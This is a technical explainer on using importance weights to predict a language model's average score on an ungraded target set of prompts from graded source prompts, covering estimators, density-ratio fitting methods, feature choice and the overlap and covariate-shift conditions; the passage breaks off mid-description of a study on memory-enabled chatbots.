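# Predicting a Language Model's Score on New Prompts with Importance Weights

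## Predicting a score on new prompts from old results

Importance weighting estimates an average over one population using a sample from another. Each sampled item is weighted by how common items like it are in the target population relative to the sample. For example, a pollster who reaches too few young people might count each young respondent twice. In language model evaluation, the items are prompts and the average is a model's score.

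A language model, the generator, has answered a set of prompts called the source set, and people or test programs have graded its answers. A second set of prompts, the target set, is a sample from the distribution of interest, such as the questions that customers send to a support assistant. Nobody has graded any answers to the target prompts. The aim is to predict the generator's average score on the target distribution from the source grades and the text of both sets of prompts. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, posed this problem for a fixed machine-learning model with a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample. They drew on polling and epidemiology, where researchers routinely adjust for differences between a sample and the population they want to study.

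Grading usually takes the most work. Checking an answer to a programming task requires a suite of tests, and Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Importance Sampling is All You Need* that people had to write more than 5,000 tests by hand for one code benchmark, BigCodeBench. They put the accuracy of automated methods for writing test suites at only about 39%. When no test can check an answer, somebody has to read it. Ungraded prompts are much easier to get, since the operator of a service often already has them in its logs.

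The other reason is that benchmark prompts differ from the prompts in a given use. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared benchmark questions about the climate with questions that real users asked language models. The benchmarks focused more on science and fact lookup, while users wanted broader, more practical knowledge and structured explanations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) found a similar gap between two benchmarks of harmful requests and 9,089 real user queries. With such a gap, the unweighted source mean, which is the generator's average score on the benchmark, can be a poor guide to its score in use. The individual grades may still be informative if the benchmark contains some prompts like those of the users.

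### The identity

Write p_S(x) for the probability of a prompt x under the source distribution and p_T(x) for its probability under the target distribution. The score function f_m(x) is the expected score of generator m on prompt x. It is an expectation because most generators choose their words partly at random and can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. The importance weight, also called the density ratio, is

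w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x).

A prompt with weight 2 is twice as probable under the target distribution as under the source distribution. The method rests on two lines of algebra, in which the sums run over all possible prompts:

E_target[f_m] = Σ p_T(x) f_m(x) = Σ p_S(x) · (p_T(x) / p_S(x)) · f_m(x)

= Σ p_S(x) w(x) f_m(x) = E_source[w f_m].

The first line multiplies and divides every term by p_S(x), and the second writes the result as an average over the source distribution. Both steps are exact and hold for any function f_m. *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models* (Grangier and Iter, 2021) applies the same steps to a language model's prediction error on two distributions of text.

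A small corollary shows when weighting matters. If f_m equals 1 everywhere, the identity reduces to E_source[w] = 1, so the weights average one over the source distribution. Subtracting the source mean from both sides of the identity then gives

E_target[f_m] − E_source[f_m] = Cov_source(w, f_m).

The unweighted source mean is therefore wrong by exactly the covariance between weight and score. If a generator does equally well on the prompts that become more common and on those that become rarer, the covariance is zero and the unweighted mean is correct. If it does better on the prompts that become more common, its average score goes up. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), who use importance weights to trace changes in a model's performance to changes in its data, likewise remark in *Why did the Model Fail?* that many shifts have no effect on a particular model and some improve its results.

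Suppose prompts come in three kinds, and a benchmark's prompts differ from those of a group of users only in how often each kind occurs. Three generators, A, B and C, have the following expected scores.

| Kind of prompt | Source share | Target share | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Explanation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
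| Practical advice | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Generator A's source mean is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72. Applying the weights gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.54, which equals the mean computed directly from the target shares.

| Generator | Unweighted source mean | Target mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.54 | −0.18 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |
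| C | 0.67 | 0.73 | +0.06 |

Generator C moves from last place on the benchmark to first for these users. A and B are almost level on the benchmark, but B is 0.13 ahead of A for these users. Someone who picked the benchmark's winner would choose B and score 0.06 lower than with C.

The calculation treats all prompts of one kind as interchangeable. *Mandoline* groups examples in a similar way. Its users write short functions that sort examples by a visible property, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not", and it computes the weights from how often each property occurs in the two samples. Most collections of prompts have no ready list of kinds with known shares, so the weights have to come from the text itself.

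### The plain and the self-normalised estimate

An evaluator has a finite source set, prompts x_1 to x_n with grades y_1 to y_n, and must replace the expectation by an average. There are two common ways to do so:

plain estimate = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) y_i

self-normalised estimate = Σ w(x_i) y_i / Σ w(x_i)

The two estimates differ only in their denominators. Since the weights average one over the source distribution, their sum is close to n in a large sample and the estimates nearly agree. In a small sample they can differ noticeably. Suppose that 100 source prompts from the example happen to include 45 factual questions, 30 explanations and 25 requests for advice, instead of the expected 50, 30 and 20. The weights now sum to 18 + 30 + 62.5 = 110.5. If each generator's grades match its expected scores exactly, the plain estimates for A, B and C are 0.56, 0.73 and 0.82, and the self-normalised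 ones are 0.51, 0.66 and 0.74. The true values are 0.54, 0.67 and 0.73, so self-normalisation brings the estimates for B and C closer to the truth but overcorrects the one for A. A generator that scored 0.95 on every kind of prompt would get a plain estimate of 1.05, which is impossible for a share of correct answers. Its self-normalised estimate would be 0.95, because a weighted average always lies within the range of the grades being averaged.

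Both estimates rank the generators in the same order. Each estimate's denominator is the same for every generator that answered this source set, so switching estimates multiplies all the predictions by a common factor. The choice matters for predicting whether a generator will reach 0.7, but not for picking the best of the three.

The plain estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples is the target mean. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) derives this from the identity in one line. The self-normalised estimate is a ratio of two random quantities and has a slight bias. According to *Worth Weighting?* (2017), the bias of its counterpart in surveys shrinks in proportion to one over the expected sample size and is zero when all outcomes are equal. The advantage of the self-normalised estimate is that it needs the weights only up to a constant factor, which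 cancels. This is convenient when the weights are themselves estimates on an uncertain scale.

Owen also gives the variances. The plain estimate has variance E_source[(w y − μ)²] / n, where μ is the target mean, and the self-normalised estimate has variance approximately E_source[w² (y − μ)²] / n. For the three generators, with answers graded right or wrong and 100 source prompts, these formulas give the following standard errors.

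| Generator | Plain | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| B | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| C | 0.085 | 0.054 |

Self-normalisation helps C most because C's successes fall on the heavily weighted prompts, so a chance surplus of those prompts inflates the plain estimate. It slightly hurts A, which mostly fails on those prompts. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) similarly reports that the self-normalised form usually has the smaller variance, with exceptions.

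Both estimates come from survey sampling. A survey statistician often draws people or farms from a list with unequal but known probabilities, and then has to correct for those differences. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, derived the estimator that divides each observation by its probability of inclusion, so that a farm with one chance in ten of selection stands for ten farms. This is equivalent to importance weighting because every unit on the list counts equally in the target, which makes the density ratio proportional to one over the probability of inclusion. The self-normalised version is named after Jaroslav Hájek, who proposed it in 1971.

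*Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) retells a joke by Debabrata Basu. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants and plans to weigh Sambo, who is of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, and gives Sambo a probability of 99/100 and each of the others 1/4,900. If Sambo is drawn, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of his weight. If Jumbo, the largest, is drawn, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The procedure is useless even though it is unbiased. Dividing by the sum of the inverse-probability weights and multiplying by 50 instead gives 50 times the weight of whichever elephant is drawn. If that is Sambo, the result is the owner's original estimate, which was fine.

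Datta and Polson also compared the estimators in less contrived examples, with samples of 100 from a population of 1,000 units whose probabilities of inclusion ran from 0.01 to 0.99. When the units' success rates lay between 0.6 and 0.9, the mean squared error was 0.031 for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and 0.007 for Hájek's. When the success rates lay between 0.1 and 0.4, the errors were 0.012 and 0.007. The gap is smaller at low success rates because, when a sample's weights happen to total too much, the error this adds to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is proportional to the mean being estimated. Self-normalising the weights, as Hájek's estimator does, therefore improves the estimate more for a strong generator than for a weak one.

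In the 1950s Hale Trotter and John Tukey suggested combining the two denominators as (1 − λ) n + λ Σ w, which gives the plain estimate at λ = 0 and the self-normalised one at λ = 1. Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, revived the idea and choose λ from the data to minimise the variance in large samples. In the three-kind example the best λ is about 0.34 for A, 0.84 for B and 1.15 for C. Each generator would then have its own denominator, so normalisation would no longer be guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

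Machine learning researchers adopted the weights to handle covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not. The usual reference is Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) still cites for rewriting target error as a weighted source average. Shimodaira studied how to fit a statistical model. In a large sample, the best weight for each observation is the density ratio if the model has the wrong form, but equal weights are best if the form is right. Predicting a generator's score does not involve fitting the generator, so the weights are unnecessary only if their covariance with the score is zero, however good the generator is.

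### Weights on prompts and weights on responses

The term "importance weighting" also covers a different calculation on language models, and the two are easy to confuse. Let P_m(r | x) be the probability that generator m gives response r to prompt x, and g(x, r) the grade of that response. The expected score under a prompt distribution p is

Σ_x p(x) Σ_r P_m(r | x) g(x, r),

where the inner sum is the score function f_m(x). Weights on prompts exchange one p for another and leave the inner sum alone. Weights on responses leave p alone and exchange one generator for another.

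Off-policy evaluation uses graded responses from an old model to estimate how a new model would have scored on the same prompts. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. Each grade gets the weight P_new(r | x) / P_old(r | x), where r is the response and x is the prompt. If the old model gives a certain response with probability 0.2 and the new one with probability 0.6, the grade of that response gets a weight of 3. Shi and colleagues introduce importance weighting through this older use, although they weight prompts rather than responses.

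Weights on responses require the probabilities that both models assign to each whole response. For a long response, each probability is a product of hundreds of small factors, so modest differences between the models can produce enormous weights. Each new model also needs a new set of weights. Weights on prompts depend only on the prompts, so the evaluator doesn't need access to any generator's internals and can use one set of weights for all of them. In the example, the same weights of 0.4, 1 and 2.5 applied to each of A, B and C. However, every generator must have answered the source set, so weights on prompts cannot predict the score of a model that nobody has run. Weights on responses can at least be used to attempt that prediction.

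The source grades can also be reused. Owen points out that values computed once can serve for many target distributions, with only the weights changing. If a company had graded twenty generators on one source set and had five groups of customers, it could make all hundred predictions with five sets of weights and no further grading. An error in one set of weights would affect the predictions for all twenty generators, though not all by the same amount.

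A simpler baseline is to grade a small random sample of the target set and take its mean score. In the related setting of text prediction, Grangier and Iter say that the choice between a small target sample and a large weighted source sample depends on their relative sizes, how uneven the weights are, and how well the weights have been estimated.

The weighted prediction is correct only if four conditions hold. First, the change must be a covariate shift, meaning that a given prompt has the same distribution of scores in both settings. Second, the distributions must overlap, so that every kind of prompt in the target distribution also occurs in the source distribution. Third, the information used to compute the weights must include everything that both differs between the two distributions and affects the score. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals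 with language models for which some of this information is missing. Fourth, the target set must be a fair sample of the prompts of interest, because the weights reproduce the mix of prompts in that sample.

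## Estimating the weights from the text of the prompts

The weights depend on p_S(x) and p_T(x), which nobody knows for real prompts. Counting prompts does not help, because most prompts longer than a few words occur only once in any collection. An evaluator must use two samples of text to estimate how the ratio of the probabilities varies across different sorts of prompts.

The evaluator first turns each prompt into features. Word counts record which words and short phrases a prompt contains, and a common version, TF-IDF, scales down the counts of words that occur in many prompts. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Declared traits are properties a person picked beforehand, such as topic, language and length. The weight depends only on a prompt's features, written x in the formulas below, so two prompts with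 the same features get the same weight.

### Training a domain classifier

A common route is to train a model to tell the two sets apart. The evaluator pools the sets, labels each prompt with the set it came from, and trains a domain classifier, often a logistic regression. Its output c(x) is the estimated probability that a prompt with features x comes from the target set. If ρ is the target set's share of the training sample, Bayes' rule gives

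c(x) = ρ p_T(x) / (ρ p_T(x) + (1 − ρ) p_S(x)).

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) cancels the denominator that they share, and solving for the ratio gives the weight:

w(x) = ((1 − ρ) / ρ) · c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 source prompts and 500 target prompts in the proportions of the earlier example. Then ρ is 1/3 and the factor (1 − ρ)/ρ is 2.

| Kind of prompt | Source prompts | Target prompts | c | c / (1 − c) | Weight |
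|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 500 | 100 | 0.167 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Explanation | 300 | 150 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Practical advice | 200 | 250 | 0.556 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

For advice, the weight is 2 × 0.556/0.444 = 2.5, the same as before. The factor of 2 only corrects for the sizes of the two samples, so it cancels in the self-normalised estimate.

The same method works with richer features. *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection* (2026) chose training data for a system that checks legal compliance by feeding features from RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language encoder, to a logistic regression. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, applied the formula to TF-IDF features of benchmark questions in an attempt to transfer a correction of AI judges' confidence scores from one benchmark to another.

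Two classifiers can split a shift into parts. To isolate a change in one variable given some others, Zhang and colleagues divide the odds c/(1 − c) from a classifier that uses all the variables by the odds from one that uses only the others. An evaluator could use this to separate a change in topics from a change in prompt length within each topic.

The formula requires c(x) to be a calibrated probability, meaning that about 80% of the prompts with an output of 0.8 should be target prompts. A classifier that only ranks prompts correctly is not enough. With samples of equal size, an error of 0.03 that moves the output from 0.95 to 0.98 raises the weight from 19 to 49, but the same error at 0.50 raises it only from 1 to 1.13. *KMM-CP* (2026), which uses density ratios to build prediction sets, warns of this sensitivity to calibration.

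Temperature scaling is a simple way to calibrate the classifier. It divides the classifier's log-odds by a constant T, chosen to fit held-out prompts. With samples of equal size, T = 2 replaces every weight by its square root, so a weight of 99 becomes about 10. Calibration alone does not make the weights useful, because a classifier that outputs ρ for every prompt is perfectly calibrated but gives every prompt a weight of 1.

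### Fitting the ratio directly

Other methods fit the ratio directly, without a classifier. Let x_1 to x_n be the source prompts and z_1 to z_N the target prompts. Most of these methods use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two prompts are. The usual choice is exp(−d²/(2σ²)) for prompts a distance d apart, where the width σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, introduced kernel mean matching (KMM). It looks for weights that make the average features of the source set match those of the target set:

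minimise ‖(1/n) Σ w_i φ(x_i) − (1/N) Σ φ(z_j)‖², with 0 ≤ w_i ≤ B and an average weight close to 1.

Here φ(x) is a long, possibly infinite, list of features defined by the kernel, and B is a ceiling on the weights. The computation uses only the similarities between pairs of prompts, not the list itself. With a rich enough kernel and full knowledge of both distributions, the solution is exactly the density ratio. With finite samples, the two averages differ even under the correct weights, and Huang and colleagues bound the gap by a multiple of √(B²/n + 1/N). If B is 10, the source set must be 100 times as large as the target set for the two terms to be equal.

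KMM's main drawback is that it produces a weight for each source prompt but no function for weighting new prompts. The evaluator therefore cannot test the weights on held-out prompts or use such a test to choose σ.

Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, solved this problem with the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP). They write the weight as a sum of kernels, w(x) = Σ θ_l K(x, c_l), centred on up to 100 randomly chosen target prompts c_l, with no negative coefficients. The method makes the weights as large as possible at the target prompts while keeping their average over the source prompts at one:

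maximise (1/N) Σ log w(z_j), subject to (1/n) Σ w(x_i) = 1.

Without the constraint, the evaluator could raise every weight indefinitely. The objective comes from minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the target distribution and the reweighted source distribution. To choose σ, the evaluator fits the weights on some of the target prompts and computes the average log weight on the rest. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to set aside any source prompts, which are usually scarcer.

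Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF) minimises the average squared difference between the fitted and the true weight over the source distribution. The true weight is unknown, but expanding the square leaves only one term that contains both weights, E_source[ŵ w]. By the identity behind importance weighting this equals E_target[ŵ], which the evaluator can estimate from the target prompts. The problem becomes

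minimise (1/2n) Σ ŵ(x_i)² − (1/N) Σ ŵ(z_j) + (λ/2) Σ θ_l²,

where the last term discourages large coefficients. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, showed that the solution requires only a system of linear equations, after which they set any negative coefficients to zero. It took them a fifth to a tenth of the time of a kernel-based logistic regression, including the choice of settings. Least-squares fitting remains in use, and *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) calls it a popular approach.

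A true density ratio can be arbitrarily large, which makes it hard to fit. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, therefore compare the target distribution with a mixture of both distributions:

r_α(x) = p_T(x) / (α p_T(x) + (1 − α) p_S(x)).

This relative ratio cannot exceed 1/α. Their method, RuLSIF, fits it by the same least-squares calculation, and uLSIF is the case α = 0. Using the relative ratio as a weight biases the prediction. At α = 0.5 the weights in the example change from 0.4, 1 and 2.5 to 0.57, 1 and 1.43. The self-normalised predictions for generators A, B and C are then 0.63, 0.70 and 0.70, so C no longer leads B as it does in the true values of 0.54, 0.67 and 0.73.

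Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) remove most of this bias in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. They fit the relative ratio, cap it slightly below 1/α, and convert it back with w = (1 − α) r / (1 − α r). In the example, 1.43 becomes 2.5 again. The conversion is the classifier formula in another form, since a domain classifier's output divided by ρ is the relative ratio for α = ρ. It also has the same weakness. Near the ceiling of 2, an error that moves r from 1.90 to 1.96 moves the weight from 19 to 49. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the true ratio even when the ratio has no upper limit, if very large values are rare enough.

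Hines and Miles (2025), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression*, place classifiers and direct methods such as KLIEP and uLSIF in one framework. Each method minimises a different Bregman divergence, a family of error measures that includes squared error. The methods differ in which errors they penalise most. Squared error, for example, strongly emphasises the largest weights.

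No method has consistently performed best in tests. Sugiyama and colleagues used nine regression and classification datasets with 7 to 21 features, 100 source examples and 500 target examples. They trained a predictor on the weighted source examples and measured its error on the target examples relative to that of a predictor trained without weights.

| Source of the weights | Average error (no weights = 1) |
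|---|---|
| KLIEP | 0.94 |
| KMM, best of three kernel widths | 0.98 |
| KMM, worst of three kernel widths | 1.20 |
| Domain classifier | 1.06 |
| Two fitted densities | 1.07 |

The standard deviation across repeated trials was around 0.4, much larger than most of these differences. Kanamori and colleagues instead measured how well each method recovered known weights between two normal distributions. The domain classifier was among the most accurate, with uLSIF close behind. KMM did poorly because its kernel width, set by a common rule of thumb, was unsuitable. None of these tests involved text or predicting a fixed model's score, so they give an evaluator of language models little reason to prefer one method.

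### Dividing one fitted density by another

The evaluator could also estimate p_T and p_S separately and divide. Kernel density estimation, for instance, places a small bump of probability on every prompt in a sample and averages the bumps. Doing this for both samples gives

ŵ(x) = p̂_T(x) / p̂_S(x).

The errors of the two estimates multiply. If p̂_T is 20% too high and p̂_S is 20% too low, the weight is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 times its correct value. Errors in the denominator distort the weight most where source prompts are rare, because even a tiny absolute error can be large relative to the true probability. A kind of prompt with a true source probability of 0.001 and an estimate of 0.0002 gets five times its proper weight. Huang and colleagues make this objection, and add that estimating two whole distributions may be unnecessary when the evaluator needs only one number for each source prompt.

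Density estimates also get worse quickly as the number of features grows. In simulations with 1 to 20 features, Sugiyama and colleagues found that the error from estimating two densities and then dividing them rose sharply, while the direct methods and the classifier did much better if their kernel widths were suitable. *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2011), a later review, concludes that this two-step approach does not perform well in practice.

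Language models can also provide densities for text, because they assign a probability to each successive word or word fragment. An evaluator could train one model on source prompts and another on target prompts, then divide the target model's probability for a whole prompt by the source model's. Errors multiply along the length of the text, so if the ratio is 2% too high at each of 100 steps, the weight is about seven times too large.

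### Matching chosen averages

Survey statisticians often skip the density ratio and require the weighted source set to agree with the target set on a few chosen averages. These might be the share of prompts in each language and the mean length. Many sets of weights satisfy such requirements. Entropy balancing selects the one closest to equal weights:

minimise Σ w_i log w_i, subject to (1/n) Σ w_i h_k(x_i) = (1/N) Σ h_k(z_j) for every chosen feature h_k, and an average weight of one.

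The entropy-balancing solution has the form w(x) = exp(a + Σ b_k h_k(x)). A logistic domain classifier produces weights of the same form, but its coefficients are fitted to predict which set a prompt came from, so the averages may not match. KLIEP gives exactly the entropy-balancing solution when its weights have this exponential form instead of being a sum of kernels.

If the features indicate a prompt's category, the prompt's weight reduces to that category's share of the target set divided by its share of the source set. Statisticians call this post-stratification, and *Mandoline* builds on the same idea.

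Estimated source shares can give better predictions than the true ones. The earlier sample of 100 source prompts happened to contain 45 factual questions, 30 explanations and 25 requests for advice. Post-stratification divides the target shares by the shares in this sample, which gives weights of 0.2/0.45 = 0.44, 0.3/0.3 = 1 and 0.5/0.25 = 2. If the target shares are known and the grades match the expected scores, the predictions for all three generators are exactly right. Weights from the true source shares left errors because they did not correct for the chance surplus of advice requests. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they trained classifiers on a deliberately biased sample of breast cancer data. KMM's estimated weights did as well as weights from the true sampling probabilities, and sometimes better.

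If the evaluator combines several categories, each combination may contain few source prompts. Twenty topics, five languages and three length bands make 300 combinations, so 1,000 source prompts average about three per combination, and many combinations are empty. Raking, a form of entropy balancing, instead weights the source prompts to match the target set's shares of topics, languages and length bands separately. It doesn't match the shares of combinations, so the weights would not reflect, for instance, that most long prompts in the target set are legal ones.

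Matching averages can give a correct prediction even when the weights differ from the density ratio. If the score function is a constant plus a weighted sum of the chosen features, matching the average of each feature also matches the average score. Any part of the score function that the features do not capture can still cause an error. Hines and Miles point out that a small set of features gives no guarantee that the weights approximate the ratio, while a very rich set makes the optimisation difficult.

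### Choosing the features

The choice of features often matters more than the choice of fitting method. In the example, if the features can identify only one of the three kinds of prompt, the evaluator must treat the other two as the same.

| What the features distinguish | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds (correct) | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Advice from the rest | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
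| Factual questions from the rest | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Explanations from the rest | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Detecting advice alone brings the predictions within about 0.02 of the truth. Detecting explanations alone does not improve them, because their share is 0.3 in both sets, so every weight is 1.

Rich features cause the opposite problem. Suppose every customer's question in the target set includes a ticket number and no benchmark question does. A classifier that uses the number separates the sets perfectly and gives no source prompt a useful weight, even if the number has no effect on the quality of the answers. Weaker irrelevant differences can also add up. Suppose ten independent traits, none of which affects the score, are each present in 60% of source prompts and 40% of target prompts. Weighting on all ten cuts the effective sample size, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread,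 by a factor of about 4.7, which makes the prediction noisier and no more accurate on average.

More features also make the ratio harder to fit. In *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that KLIEP and uLSIF recovered the shape of a ratio with two features but did much worse with ten. They explain this with a bound on the number of kernels or other building blocks needed for an error of ε, which is of order (1/ε)^(d/s) for d features and a ratio of smoothness s. For ε = 0.1 and s = 2, this is 10 building blocks with two features and 100,000 with ten. An embedding often has hundreds or thousands of features. Wang and colleagues approximate the ratio by a product of functions that each depend on a single weighted sum of the features, and report better results than existing methods. Their method still requires the ratio to have a fairly simple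 structure.

Afrin and Shihab had trouble with rich text features when they computed weights between pairs of eight benchmarks, which covered tasks as different as arithmetic word problems and programming. In the median case, their TF-IDF classifier separated source from target questions perfectly. It gave all the source questions similar outputs, and after clipping and rescaling, the weights were almost equal, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. The weighted correction of the judges' confidence scores did no better than the unweighted one. But each classifier had only 40 questions to train on. A linear classifier with more word features than texts can usually separate its training texts wherever they come from, so perfect separation may overstate how different the benchmarks are.

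A compromise is to estimate the weights from a few features that are related to the score. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that fitting ratios on raw inputs was difficult in all its experiments, and that fitting them on a short list of scores computed from each input worked better. For a language model, the features might be the prompt's topic, language, length and estimated difficulty. The source grades can help in choosing them, since they show which features go with high or low scores. The useful features may differ between generators. For example, language matters much more for a generator that is weak in Polish than for one that is equally good in every language.

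Recent research has focused on source and target sets that are far apart, a problem called the density chasm. One approach inserts intermediate distributions between source and target and multiplies the density ratios between neighbours, so a weight of 1,024 can be the product of ten ratios of 2. With equal numbers of samples from each distribution, a single classifier would have to output 0.999 for such a prompt, while each of ten classifiers would have to output only 0.667. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* used ten such steps for its large image datasets. Other methods follow a continuous path between the distributions, which usually requires slow numerical integration. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates that integral in a single step. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) notes that all these established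 methods need samples from both distributions. These methods also cannot supply missing source prompts. If the source set contains only two requests for legal advice, the prediction for legal advice depends on just two grades, even if both weights are exact.

A pretrained model can sometimes replace the target sample. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. CLIP's training makes exp(a · similarity), where a is a constant, proportional to an image's probability given a caption divided by its overall probability. Uchiyama and colleagues weighted training images by their similarity to a description such as "A photo of food", and the resulting models classified images from the described domain better than models trained without weights. An evaluator who had only a description of the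 target prompts could try the same with a text encoder trained in a similar way. The weights would depend strongly on a, which Uchiyama and colleagues lowered from almost 100 to 10 to keep the computation stable. A difference of 0.1 in similarity changes the weight by a factor of 2.7 at a = 10 and about 22,000 at a = 100.

### Held-out folds and balance checks

A flexible classifier can memorise the source prompts it trains on and output values near zero for them, which makes their weights too small. Cross-fitting avoids this by never weighting a prompt with a classifier that trained on it. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a version in which the evaluator divides both sets into folds, trains a classifier on all but one fold, and applies it to the source prompts in the remaining fold. With 1,000 source prompts, 500 target prompts and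 five folds, each classifier trains on 800 source and 400 target prompts and weights 200 source prompts. The factor (1 − ρ)/ρ comes from the sizes of the training samples, here 800/400 = 2. Prompts written from one template should stay in the same fold, or the classifier will in effect train on the prompts it weights.

The uLSIF objective, computed on held-out prompts without its penalty term, can also be used to compare fitting methods, since it applies to any weight function, including one from a classifier. But it is a poor way to choose features. At the true ratio the objective equals −½ E_source[w²], so it is lowest for features that separate the sets most sharply, whether or not those features affect the model's score.

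After weighting, the evaluator should check whether the weighted source set resembles the target set. The simplest check is whether the average weight is close to one before any rescaling. The next is to compare weighted source averages with target averages, feature by feature. For example, the evaluator who can detect only advice gives it a weight of 2.5 and everything else a weight of 0.625. The weighted source set then matches the target's 50% advice, but it contains 31% factual questions instead of 20% and 19% explanations instead of 30%. Someone who labelled a few hundred prompts by kind would notice the discrepancy.

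The check has to include features that weren't used to fit the weights. Entropy balancing matches its chosen averages by construction, so agreement on those averages doesn't show that the weights work. If the weights come from embeddings, the evaluator can compare topics, languages and lengths. The evaluator can also train a second classifier to tell the weighted source prompts from the target prompts. If it can still tell them apart on held-out prompts, the weights have left a difference uncorrected. Such a test would have revealed the problem with Afrin and Shihab's weights, which had a reassuringly high effective sample size only because they barely changed the source set.

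## Conditions under which the weighted prediction is correct

Weights can pass every balance check and still give a wrong prediction, because the checks compare only texts, while the proof also makes assumptions about scores. The generator's expected score on prompt x is f_S(x) under the conditions of the source evaluation and f_T(x) in the setting of interest. With exact weights and a large source set, the weighted average approaches E_target[f_S], but the evaluator wants E_target[f_T]. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if each prompt has the same expected score in both settings. The identity behind the weights also requires overlap, because it divides by p_S(x).

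### Overlap

The formal version of overlap is that the target distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the source distribution. For every set A of prompts,

P_S(A) = 0 implies P_T(A) = 0.

Absolute continuity requires that every kind of prompt in the target distribution also occur in the source distribution. The source may contain kinds of prompts that the target lacks, because these get a weight of zero. Shi and colleagues make absolute continuity the only formal assumption of their proof for code benchmarks, and concede that it is hard to meet across domains or languages.

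A failure of overlap is easy to miss. Suppose 10% of the target prompts are in Polish and the source distribution has none. The weighted sum includes only source prompts, so it leaves out the Polish ones, and the exact weights average 0.9 over the source distribution instead of 1. Extreme weights, which Shi and colleagues treat as the sign of a violation, come from kinds of prompt that are rare in the source. When a kind is missing altogether, the only sign in the weights is that their average is below 1. Methods that force the average to 1, such as KLIEP and entropy balancing, remove that sign too. It is safer to read the held-out target prompts to which the domain classifier gives a probability close to 1 of coming from the target.

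No finite sample can prove that overlap holds or fails. If Polish prompts make up 0.1% of the source distribution, a source set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none. Whether overlap holds also depends on how finely prompts are grouped. Hardly any target prompt has a counterpart in the source if the wording must match exactly, but all of them may if prompts are sorted into three broad kinds. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes incomplete coverage as typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning. Overlap holds even if a kind of prompt makes up only one in a million of the source distribution, but the estimate would have an enormous variance.

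### The same scores for the same prompt

Covariate shift requires f_S and f_T to be the same function. For a language model, this means that the evaluator must hold fixed everything besides the prompt that can affect a grade:

- the version of the model
- the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model
- the decoding settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is
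- tools such as web search
- the earlier conversation and any stored memory of the user
- the grader and the grading rules

If any of these changes, the prediction is off by E_target[f_S − f_T], the average change in score over the target prompts. In the three-kind example, half of the target prompts ask for practical advice. If an update to the model raises its score on advice by 0.1 and changes nothing else, a prediction from the old grades will be 0.05 too low. Better weights cannot correct this, because the source grades were collected before the update.

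Benchmarks usually send each question to a model with no memory of the user, but many people use chatbots that store facts about them. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) tested how much this difference matters in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied back the answers. For comparison, they also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through an API without memory.

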